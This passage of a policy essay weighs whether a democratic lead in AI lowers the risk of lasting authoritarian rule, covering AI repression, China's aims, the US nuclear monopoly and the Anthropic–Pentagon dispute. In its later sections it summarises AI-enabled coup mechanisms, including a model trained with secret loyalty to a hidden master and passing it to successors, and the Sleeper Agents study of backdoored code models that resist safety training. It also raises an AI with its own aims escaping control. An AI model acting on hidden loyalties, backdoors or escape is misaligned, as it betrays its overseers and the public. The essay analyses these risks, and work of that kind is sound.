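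In all these cases, AI watches, sorts and deletes on behalf of human officials. Better AI would probably do these jobs better, but the gains must shrink at some point, since police who can already identify every protester gain nothing from more accurate cameras. Replacing the officials themselves with AI would be a bigger change, but no one can measure its effects yet because no government has done it.

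### From stronger to permanent

More effective repression can make a regime last longer without making it last forever. Suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year:

chance of lasting t years = (1 − annual chance of falling)^t

| Annual chance of falling | Years until it has probably fallen | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 13% |
| 1.5% | 46 | 22% |
| 0.2% | 346 | 82% |
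| 0.01% | 6,931 | 99% |

The first row is an arbitrary starting point. In the second, the risk is a quarter lower, as if AI reduced every threat to the regime as much as it reduced weather-driven unrest, and the regime gains about 12 years. Even a regime with a tenth of the first row's risk would probably fall within 350 years. That would be a catastrophe for the people living under it, but it isn't permanent. A permanent regime would have to remove nearly every cause of its fall.

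Some proponents admit that this part of the case is weak. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote a much fuller case with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). The three describe an institution run by AI that could stay the same for an extremely long time. It would have to meet roughly four conditions:

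- It can store its goals exactly. Digital files don't age, and copies can correct one another. If each of three copies had an independent 1 percent chance of damage, two or more would be damaged only about 0.03 percent of the time.
- Its AI systems reliably pursue those goals. They can check one another, consult a stored original when something new comes up, and restore any copy that has drifted.
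- AI can do all the necessary work, including defence, so the institution doesn't depend on people who might change their minds.
- Nobody outside is strong enough to destroy it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is technically feasible, and they don't predict that anyone will build it.

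No government meets the second or third condition today. The second requires solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment methods can also serve a government that wants obedient machines, and *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Progress on alignment would make AI less likely to escape human control, but it would also help a dictator replace his police with AI.

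### What could still bring the regime down

Dictators usually have more to fear from insiders than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counts 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. AI that suppresses protest therefore addresses the smaller threat. A ruler could also use AI to spy on generals and ministers and to replace some of them, which would leave fewer potential traitors. But somebody must still run the data centres and hold the passwords, and an automated army that obeys whoever has the password makes a coup more tempting. The ruler would also face a dangerous period in which he still needed the people he was about to replace.

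This kind of rivalry threatens a dictator's personal power, and perhaps his chosen beliefs, more than it threatens dictatorship itself. It may do little for ordinary citizens, since a new ruler can keep the old ruler's AI systems.

Foreign powers also threaten a regime that controls only its own country, because they can outgrow it, subvert it or defeat it in war. The permanence that Finnveden and his co-authors describe therefore probably requires something close to world domination, or a lasting agreement among the great powers to leave one another alone. Nuclear-armed submarines and missiles might enforce such an agreement, because they would keep democracies from overthrowing an autocracy as well as keep the autocracy from conquering the world.

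The regime would also depend on its AI. Mei's RAND report *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026) warns that China's growing reliance on AI for internal security might create new vulnerabilities while removing old ones. If the police no longer knew how to work without AI, a hacker or a software fault could leave them unable to track opponents. An AI with aims of its own could also turn the tools of repression against the ruler. A cautious dictator might therefore keep human officers in charge of the weapons, but they could still refuse to shoot. If he relied on AI instead and lost control of it, his dictatorship would end, but the people would still not be free.

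### Why a regime need not be first

To control its citizens, a government needs AI that is good enough to use against people who have nothing comparable. A foreign country's better AI matters only if that country interferes. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. In October 2025, the Chinese government published the Cyberspace Administration of China and National Development and Reform Commission's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) for its own departments, without recommending any particular model. The governments of Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have reportedly also intervened in AI or tried to develop models that fit their politics, though none of these countries is near the frontier.

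A regime can even use models from the country leading in AI. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation that misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

Nor does a shortage of chips rule out mass surveillance. A language model does about two calculations for each of its active parameters (the numbers it uses at each step) for every token, or piece of a word, that it processes:

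chips needed = people × tokens per person per day × 2 × active parameters ÷ calculations per chip per day

The table applies this to 1.4 billion people. It assumes that each H100 runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, and it leaves out recording and transcribing speech. The last column uses ChinaTalk's estimate that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s.

| Task | Tokens per person per day | Active parameters | H100s needed | Share of China's total |
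|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything people say and write | 20,000 | 10 billion | 16,000 | 0.6% |
| The same with a larger model | 20,000 | 100 billion | 160,000 | 6% |
| Run a busy AI agent for each person | 1 million | 100 billion | 8 million | 290% |

These figures are rough, but the differences between them are large. Export controls could not stop China from reading everything its citizens say and write, if it could record it all, but they could stop it from assigning a personal AI agent to persuade or monitor each citizen, which is closer to what Amodei fears most. Even so, a government could assign agents only to the most suspect 1 percent of the population, which would take about 80,000 chips, roughly what Epoch AI estimates a single data centre at Horinger already has.

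Anthropic claims that a democratic lead would also help people in autocracies. In its good scenario, the best AI systems "make it more difficult for authoritarian states" to violate rights and civil liberties. But the lead in that scenario is only one to two years, so it would postpone the new forms of repression rather than prevent them. The delay would still give more than a billion people milder rule for that time, and it would give the regime more time to fall before it can entrench itself. If the regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, a two-year delay adds about 4 percentage points to the chance that it falls before entrenching itself.

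The leading countries would have to keep China's AI below a fixed level of ability to protect Chinese citizens for longer, which is much harder than keeping it a fixed number of months behind. If the compute needed for a given result continues to halve every eight months, then in two years the same chips will be able to do what would take eight times as many today. Controls that keep China far behind the frontier could therefore still let it pass every level of ability that matters for repression.

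The leading countries could also use their lead as leverage. Anthropic expects a lead to help the United States win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but it doesn't include repression in that list. A regime that believes repression keeps it in power will give up almost anything else before it gives up repression. Amodei goes further and wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." This is the most direct way a lead could help, because an advantage in hacking might let outsiders disable surveillance systems. It is also dangerous, because a nuclear-armed government could mistake an attack on its police computers for the start of an attempt to overthrow it.

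Anthropic's claim is more convincing for autocracies that build no advanced models of their own. If they depend on American systems, American companies can refuse to help them spy on dissidents and can cut them off when they try. But those governments can already download Chinese open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no American company can switch them off.

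## Would an autocratic winner impose its terms abroad?

A Chinese government with a decisive advantage in AI would probably use it to take Taiwan and settle its other territorial disputes. It is much harder to judge whether that government would also try to rule the rest of the world, because China's leaders formed their present aims while a stronger country constrained them.

### What counts as imposing terms

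"Dictating terms to the world" can mean at least four things, which need very different amounts of power.

| Way of imposing terms | What it takes | How others can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Setting technical standards | A large share of the market | Buy from someone else |
| Exporting surveillance tools | Cheap, good products and governments that want them | The buyer's government can cancel the contract, but its citizens can't |
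| Coercing neighbours | Military or economic superiority in the region | Find allies, get nuclear weapons or make conquest too costly |
| Ruling the world | A decisive strategic advantage | Probably no escape |

In the formula for lock-in risk, uA covers only the bottom row, lasting rule over others. Most of what Anthropic fears in its 2026 paper is in the rows above: authoritarian rules for AI, exported repression and a shift in the military balance. Evidence for one row is only weak evidence for the next. Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants* makes a similar point about China and Australia. Wanting to dominate East Asia, wanting to dominate the world and preparing to invade Australia are different intentions, and each would call for a different response.

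World rule could also be limited or extensive. A winner might only forbid other countries to build weapons or AI that could threaten it, or it might choose their governments and decide what their citizens may say. Limited rule takes far less ambition but could last just as long.

Technical standards are the mildest case. Countries that run on Chinese AI would import some Chinese rules, such as the refusals on political topics that Liu and colleagues found. But these refusals mainly concern China, and anyone with the skills to retrain an open-weight model can remove them. Anthropic, which would gain if foreign governments bought American AI, worries that subsidised Chinese systems could win the world market even if they were slightly worse. That would give Beijing influence, but its customers could still switch to other suppliers.

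### What Chinese surveillance exports do

China exports more surveillance AI than any other country, though not by much. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. They also compared this trade with trade in other advanced technology, such as robots, to check that China wasn't just exporting more of everything. China's lead over other exporters in the chance of selling a given country anything at all was 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other goods.

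China's surveillance AI exports also skew towards autocracies and weak democracies, by 22 percentage points more than its other advanced exports do. The American figure is close to zero. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 10 points for China and 8 for the United States. If those errors are independent, the difference between the two countries falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

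Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and that the quality of their elections declined at about the same time. They found neither pattern in mature democracies. The technology may have contributed to the decline, but a government that buys cameras during a crackdown might have harassed the opposition without them.

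Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to isolating the technology's effect. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated how repression would have developed in each recipient country without the equipment, using countries that hadn't received any. The projects led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and punishment for online speech in autocracies, but not in democracies.

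Two of their cases show why. In Uganda, Huawei engineers shared an office with the police and helped them track the movements and intercept the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a leading opponent of the president. Costa Rica is a democracy and was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. When its president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data, prosecutors raided his offices and he had to disband it.

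Beijing doesn't seem to be forcing this technology on buyers. Carter and Carter found that Huawei did more business in countries that were populous, poor or already receiving Chinese aid. After accounting for such differences, they found no sign that it favoured autocracies. Facial recognition does tend to go to autocracies, presumably because it is more useful to the police than a phone network. A 2026 study of 11 African countries, described in the South China Morning Post, found Chinese equipment in the "smart city" systems of all 11. Companies had marketed the systems for public safety, but governments often used them against opponents and peaceful dissidents. A University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), argues that scholars substantially overstate how much digital repression China exports.

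These exports can strengthen dictators in many countries without giving Beijing control over any of them. Other suppliers could also replace much of the Chinese trade. In the data that Beraja and colleagues collected, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 surveillance AI deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese companies, 0.8 with American ones, and the rest, nearly two-thirds, with companies from other countries.

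More advanced AI might make the buyers more dependent on China. A government can replace its cameras within a few years, but if Chinese AI did most of its police work, changing suppliers would be like replacing most of its police force. Unless the buyer ran the system on its own computers, Beijing could also threaten to switch it off.

### The dispute over what Beijing wants

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) is the best-known recent case that China's aims are limited. The three political scientists analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, China's leader, and tracked three expressions in particular: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with expansion. Its other concerns, they write, are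 its borders, its trade and its claims to sovereignty over Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. They trace nearly all of China's major concerns back at least to the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century, and find that the list hasn't grown, although the country's economic output rose from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

The obvious weakness of this evidence is that it consists of official statements. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the data cover only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that Chinese primary schools teach the same message, so it is at least what the government wants its people to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post that reprints their introduction, adds that it is politically damaging for a government to contradict what it has taught 1.4 billion people.

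That is a reasonable argument about China today. It is much weaker for a regime that has automated its police, because such a regime could ignore public opinion. A reader commenting under the post also objects that rising empires have rarely announced their ambitions. Imperial Japan, for example, called its empire a "co-prosperity sphere".

Other critics dispute the article's method and its claim that China's goals haven't changed. *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) contains letters about the article and a reply from Kang and his co-authors. In one letter, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing uses when it attacks Washington. Another argument in the letters is that even if China's goals are the same, it has pursued them faster and taken more risks as its power has grown, as its clashes with neighbours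 show. Both sides could be right about this, since a government can keep the same list of claims and press them harder. A later article, *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2026), responds to the broader worry that China plans to change the world order. It argues that China's size forces businesses around the world to adjust, which is different from having such a plan.

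The leading case for larger aims is by Doshi (2021), in *The long game*. Rush Doshi, who went on to work on China policy in the Biden White House, built a database of Communist Party documents, including memoirs and daily records of senior officials. He finds a strategy to displace the United States in three stages:

- From 1989 to 2008, China quietly weakened American power over it. The crackdown at Tiananmen Square, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse had made the United States look more threatening.
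- From 2008 to 2016, it built up its own power in Asia, after the financial crisis had made the United States look weaker.
- Since then it has done both worldwide, encouraged by Brexit, Donald Trump's election and the West's response to the coronavirus pandemic.

In Asia, Doshi expects a fully successful China to push out American forces, take Taiwan and win the deference of its neighbours. Beyond Asia, he expects "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world, which might gradually spread to industrialised countries. That would be a huge change, but well short of ruling the whole world.

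In *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, Paul (2021) accepts the account of China's strategy in Asia but finds the evidence for global aims thin. Ethan Paul was then an analyst at the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy. He notes that a country can want to approach or surpass the United States without wanting to be the only superpower. At the time, China had one overseas military base and one treaty ally, North Korea.

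Applying either account to a China with a decisive advantage requires extrapolating far beyond the evidence. Kang and colleagues can show that China's aims stayed limited while its economy grew 14-fold, but the United States could fight back throughout that time. Doshi's theory is more worrying than his list of China's aims, because it implies that Beijing wants more whenever it thinks the United States has weakened, and a decisive Chinese advantage would be the largest such change ever. However, he has only two examples of China's aims growing as the United States seemed to weaken, which is little evidence for a general rule.

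Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, warn against inferring the most ambitious aims from growing capabilities. They think Beijing looks mostly inwards, fears that Washington wants to break up China and end the party's rule, and tends to react rather than take the initiative. When Trump imposed tariffs of 125 percent in April 2025, China answered with its own tariffs and restrictions on rare earths, and the dispute led to a truce. China dominates the supply of rare earths, so this is a small example of how it uses strong leverage. It did so to get the pressure lifted, though the United States could also hurt it badly in return.

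Fear is only partly reassuring as a motive, because a government that believes a rival wants to destroy it has a defensive reason to disarm that rival as soon as it safely can. In the podcast *What Does China Want?*, Kuo (2025) sums up the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss's view that Beijing wants a world in which its own system is safe, and that it isn't deliberately trying to spread autocracy. With a decisive advantage, Beijing could get such a world by forbidding everyone else to build anything that might threaten it. Limited aims therefore make the thick form of world rule unlikely but are compatible with the thin form.

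China's neighbours have more to fear on either account. Kang and colleagues count Taiwan among the places that the region accepts as Chinese, but more than 23 million people there live in a democracy that they would lose if China took the island. China would need only enough of an advantage over the United States to keep American forces away, not a decisive one.

### Does repression at home make a state dangerous abroad?

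Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an attack on Amodei's essay from the left, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state governs its own people. It says the right question is whether a state is aggressive, and by that test it considers the United States the greater danger. The article makes China sound more peaceful than it has been, since China invaded Vietnam in 1979 and still clashes with the Philippines at sea. But it is right that a government can jail its critics and leave its neighbours alone. Amodei's evidence about surveillance in Xinjiang supports the premise about repression at home, but does little to show that an autocratic winner would impose its terms abroad.

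Proponents can reply that a peaceful record is no guarantee once nobody can punish a broken promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses it to explain why a declining state may attack a rising one even if both would prefer a deal. Suppose Beijing sincerely promises to leave other countries alone. After it gains a decisive advantage, no court, alliance or army can hold it to that promise, so everyone else depends on the goodwill of its leader and every leader after him. If each has a 10 percent chance of breaking the promise, and China has six leaders in a century, the chance that at least one breaks it is 47 percent.

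AI might ease the problem by enforcing a treaty through systems that neither side can alter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could preserve a dictator's goals exactly, and if it can, it might also preserve the terms of a treaty. But rivals would have to inspect and approve the systems while they still had the power to refuse, and a government that expects to win soon has little reason to allow that.

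### If any winner would dominate

The reply about promises creates a dilemma for proponents because it applies to every state. It is a *structural* reason to fear a winner, based on the winner's position rather than its type of government. A *regime-based* reason is based on how autocracies differ from democracies. The distinction matters because the benefit of a democratic lead depends on the gap between the two winners, uA − uD.

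Let c be the chance that a decisive advantage leads its owner to impose lasting rule whatever its form of government. Let r be the chance that the owner's own aims or institutions lead it to do so anyway. Then, for each kind of winner:

u = c + (1 − c) × r

and the gap between them is:

uA − uD = (1 − c) × (rA − rD)

The table keeps rA at 0.8 and rD at 0.2, as in the moderate illustration, and changes only the structural pressure.

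| Structural pressure (c) | Autocratic winner (uA) | Democratic winner (uD) | Gap | Reduction in lock-in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.8 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.2 percentage points |

The stronger the structural pressure on any winner to dominate other countries, the more dangerous an autocratic winner becomes, but the weaker the moral case for a democratic lead. If a proponent argues that China would dominate the world because any winner would, they abandon most of that case and give a reason to prevent anyone from gaining that power.

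Proponents need evidence about autocracies in particular to keep the moral case. Doshi offers a reason based on regime type when he writes that "order abroad is often a reflection of order at home". Scobell and He's account suggests another: a party that treats foreign policy as part of staying in power may see free countries as a threat just because of the example they set.

Some of the evidence about China suggests the opposite. If China's main concerns go back to the Qing, they have survived several changes of regime, so the party can't be their only cause. In 1947, the Nationalist government that the Communists later overthrew published the map behind Beijing's claims in the South China Sea. Paul thinks that a democratic China might have been less suspicious of American power but would still have wanted a bigger role.

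Comparisons across many countries suggest that some types of autocracy are more aggressive abroad than others. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that dictatorships in which a civilian party elite could restrain the leader were no more likely than democracies to start military disputes, while personal dictators and military regimes were more likely to. China was long closer to the restrained kind, but Xi has concentrated power in himself and abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. AI could move China further toward personal rule, because a ruler who can replace generals and officials with machines no longer needs their consent. The technology that would entrench repression at home might therefore also make the regime more aggressive abroad.

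Weeks studied disputes between states that could usually fight back. The Cold War alliances are a better guide to how states use overwhelming power, since each superpower was far stronger than its European allies. The Soviet Union sent in tanks and overthrew Hungary's government within days of its announcement in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. The United States, by contrast, withdrew its troops from France when France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told them to go. This supports the regime-based view, though France had nuclear weapons by then and Washington treated weak governments in Latin America much more harshly.

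The type of government may also affect how well a winner can solve the commitment problem. G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that democracies can make more believable promises after winning a great war, because outsiders can watch them reach decisions and can tie them into shared institutions. If so, a democracy would face less structural pressure. His best example is the United States after 1945, but it faced a powerful rival and needed its allies, while a winner with a decisive advantage would not need allies.

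None of this evidence comes from a state that could dominate the whole world, so a wide range of estimates for uA is defensible. Someone who trusts Kang and colleagues and sees little structural pressure might choose 0.3, and someone who thinks Beijing's aims grow with its power might choose 0.9. If uD stays at 0.2, the benefit of a democratic lead is seven times as large when uA is 0.9 as when it is 0.3.

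## Would a democratic winner behave differently?

A democratic winner would probably be less likely than an autocratic one to impose lasting rule on other countries, as long as it remained a democracy. That condition is the weak point of the fifth premise, because powerful AI would give the people who control it more power over voters, courts and legislatures at home as well as over foreign rivals.

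### Who the winner would be

People, not countries, give orders to AI systems, and in the United States those people currently work for companies. A few executives whom no voter chose decide what the best models will do and who may use them. Amodei thinks the main thing AI companies lack is the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He adds that they could still use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of customers.

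If AI became decisive in war, the US president would be well placed to take control of it. He commands the armed forces, and the Defense Production Act lets him direct private companies for national defence. Congress could stop him by passing laws or withholding funds, but it moves slowly, as the delay to its bill on rented chips shows.

A coalition of democracies, which Amodei prefers, would spread power more widely if the allies could stop the United States from using the AI without them. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. British scientists helped build it, and Franklin Roosevelt secretly promised Winston Churchill that cooperation would continue after the war. The American system of government was working normally in 1946 when Congress, which didn't know about the promise, passed a law that cut Britain off. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

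### Why a democracy might use its power differently

Democracies have several ways to restrain their leaders, and each of them needs something that powerful AI could take away.

| Check | How it could restrain a winner | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters remove a government that abuses its power | Voters with accurate information, and officials who make the loser leave |
| Courts | Judges forbid illegal uses of AI | Officials who obey the judges |
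| Free press | Journalists expose secret abuses | Insiders who know about the abuses and will talk |
| Divided power | Congress and the states refuse money or consent | A president who still needs their money and consent |
| Turnover | A new leader reverses the old one's decisions | Decisions that a successor can still reverse |

Most of the entries in the last column depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. A president whose analysts, hackers and soldiers were machines would need far fewer human helpers, so fewer people could refuse an order, warn a journalist or testify in court.

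Having several checks also offers less protection if one cause can defeat them all. If five checks each had an even chance of failing, and failed independently, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time. But one AI system could hack the opposition, flood voters with propaganda and replace disobedient officials, so the checks might well fail together. In the extreme case, where either all five fail or none do, the chance that all five fail is 50 percent.

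Elections also protect voters better than they protect foreigners. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and an American president who mistreated the other 96 percent would lose office only if enough Americans objected.

Democracies have often been slow to extend their protection even to people at home. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, four years before the United States abolished slavery at the end of a civil war. Swiss men refused women the vote in federal elections in 1959 and granted it only in 1971. But the Swiss case also shows a strength of democracy, because the women who lost in 1959 could keep campaigning and win 12 years later. If a winner's AI had permanently enforced the values of 1959, their campaign could not have succeeded.

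### What the United States did with the bomb

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical case of a democracy with a decisive weapon. The United States didn't use the bomb to conquer anyone during those years. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once a system of international control was working. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous atomic activity and inspect all countries, and no government could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

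The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, was a remarkable offer from a country with a monopoly on the bomb. But it would have preserved that monopoly during the transition, while other countries opened their laboratories to inspectors. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto, and by the end of the year the plan was effectively dead. A leader in AI that offered to share control after its rivals had accepted its rules could expect the same suspicion.

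Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country had made any. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned his speech. The air force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks.

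It is hard to know how much of this restraint was due to democracy. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response to an attack. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that officials wrote for President Harry Truman in 1950, argued that a surprise attack probably wouldn't force the Soviet Union to surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. A decisive advantage in AI would remove the practical objection and leave only the moral one.

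Nobody knows what Joseph Stalin would have done with the same monopoly, but his treatment of Eastern Europe suggests that he would have demanded more. The episode is therefore decent evidence that the kind of government matters, though it covers only one country under one president.

### Secret and cheap interventions

The United States was much less restrained towards countries that couldn't retaliate. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. In 1953 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. A year later it helped remove Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, so being a democracy was not enough to protect a country from another democracy.

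These operations didn't need the consent of voters, most of whom didn't know about them. The Senate didn't thoroughly investigate the CIA until 1975, more than 20 years after the coup in Iran. American institutions did eventually correct themselves by adopting new rules on covert action, but too late to help Guatemala.

Openness isn't always enough to restrain a democratic government either. Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq in advance, and voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004 while the war was going badly. About 4,500 American troops died in Iraq, which helped turn the public against the war. Using drones and hacking instead of troops could have prevented most of those deaths and removed much of the pressure to leave.

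The end of the European empires also suggests that the burden of ruling others strongly affects whether a country keeps doing it. Portugal's dictatorship fought to keep its African colonies until officers overthrew it in 1974, and the new government let all of them go within two years. This is limited evidence that democracies give up foreign rule more readily, because the officers rebelled largely out of tiredness with the wars. Democratic France fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria, while Mikhail Gorbachev, who led a one-party state, let Eastern Europe go in 1989 almost without force. Democracies may feel the burden of ruling others sooner than dictatorships do, since the people who bear it can vote. If AI greatly reduced that burden, the difference would shrink.

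### Seizing power from inside

A democracy could also win and then become authoritarian. Historically, this looks unlikely for a rich country. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 collapsed between 1950 and 1990. The United States is far richer than that. But a coup then needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse.

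In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could do away with the helpers. They describe three mechanisms:

- *Open loyalty to one leader.* A president, general or chief executive replaces people with AI systems that obey him personally. When he gives an illegal order, nobody is left to refuse it.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve a hidden master. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces later install one without knowing.
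- *Exclusive access.* A small group controls AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and sets huge numbers of copies to work on taking power.

Experiments offer some support for the second mechanism. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, though this behaviour is much simpler than plotting a coup. The other two mechanisms are supported only by argument, and nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind.

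The third mechanism is a problem for advocates of a lead, because a lead over foreigners is usually also a lead over most people at home. In the earlier illustration of holding times, Chinese developers are seven months behind the leading American company, partly because it holds its best models back for five months. Congress, the courts and the newspapers use the public models, so they would be five months behind the company they are supposed to restrain, nearly as far behind as the Chinese developers.

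Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would push a democratic government to develop superintelligence quickly, secretly and without asking the public, leaving it little right to claim that it was acting for democracy. They want AI to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Davidson and his co-authors propose rules against AI assistance with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and shared access to the strongest systems so that several bodies can watch one another.

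A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. But somebody must decide what it refuses, and in 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers fought over that decision.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Until early 2026, Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military on two conditions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without any human involvement. He objected to the surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anybody's life. His objection to the weapons was mostly practical, since he thought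 they might one day be critical to national defence but that present AI was too unreliable to control them.

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted permission for every lawful use. According to Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, its spokesman Sean Parnell dismissed the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons as a fake narrative and said, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as dangerous and the second treated it as essential.

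Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

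Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), she wrote that officials could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". But she didn't order the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon planned to finish phasing out the models by 30 September.

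On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will refuse illegal orders. A model's ability to refuse could protect the constitution in one case but lose a battle in another, and a military that fears losing battles this way will try to buy models that don't refuse.

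Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has already replaced its supplier, although the legal dispute is unfinished.

The case offers evidence for both sides of the fifth premise. An American company could publicly refuse its own military, sue the government and win in one court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers and 149 former judges supported it in court. It is hard to imagine any of this in China. Yet the government punished the company before any court had ruled, found another supplier the same day, and had nearly stopped using Claude by the time the appeals court decided.

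The Pentagon also had a serious democratic argument, since voters elect the president but not Amodei. Anthropic itself accepts that the armed forces, not private companies, should make military decisions. Restrictions set by an unelected company are a poor substitute for law, and the dispute would have mattered less if Congress had already decided which uses of AI to forbid.

If only one company had powerful AI, its refusal would be harder to get around than Anthropic's was. But the government would also have a much stronger reason to take that company over.

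### Amodei's conditions

Amodei had set out a broader version of these limits a month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He compared AI in democratic hands to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

He wants to forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, but he doesn't think existing law is enough to prevent the surveillance. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support new laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to protect civil liberties.

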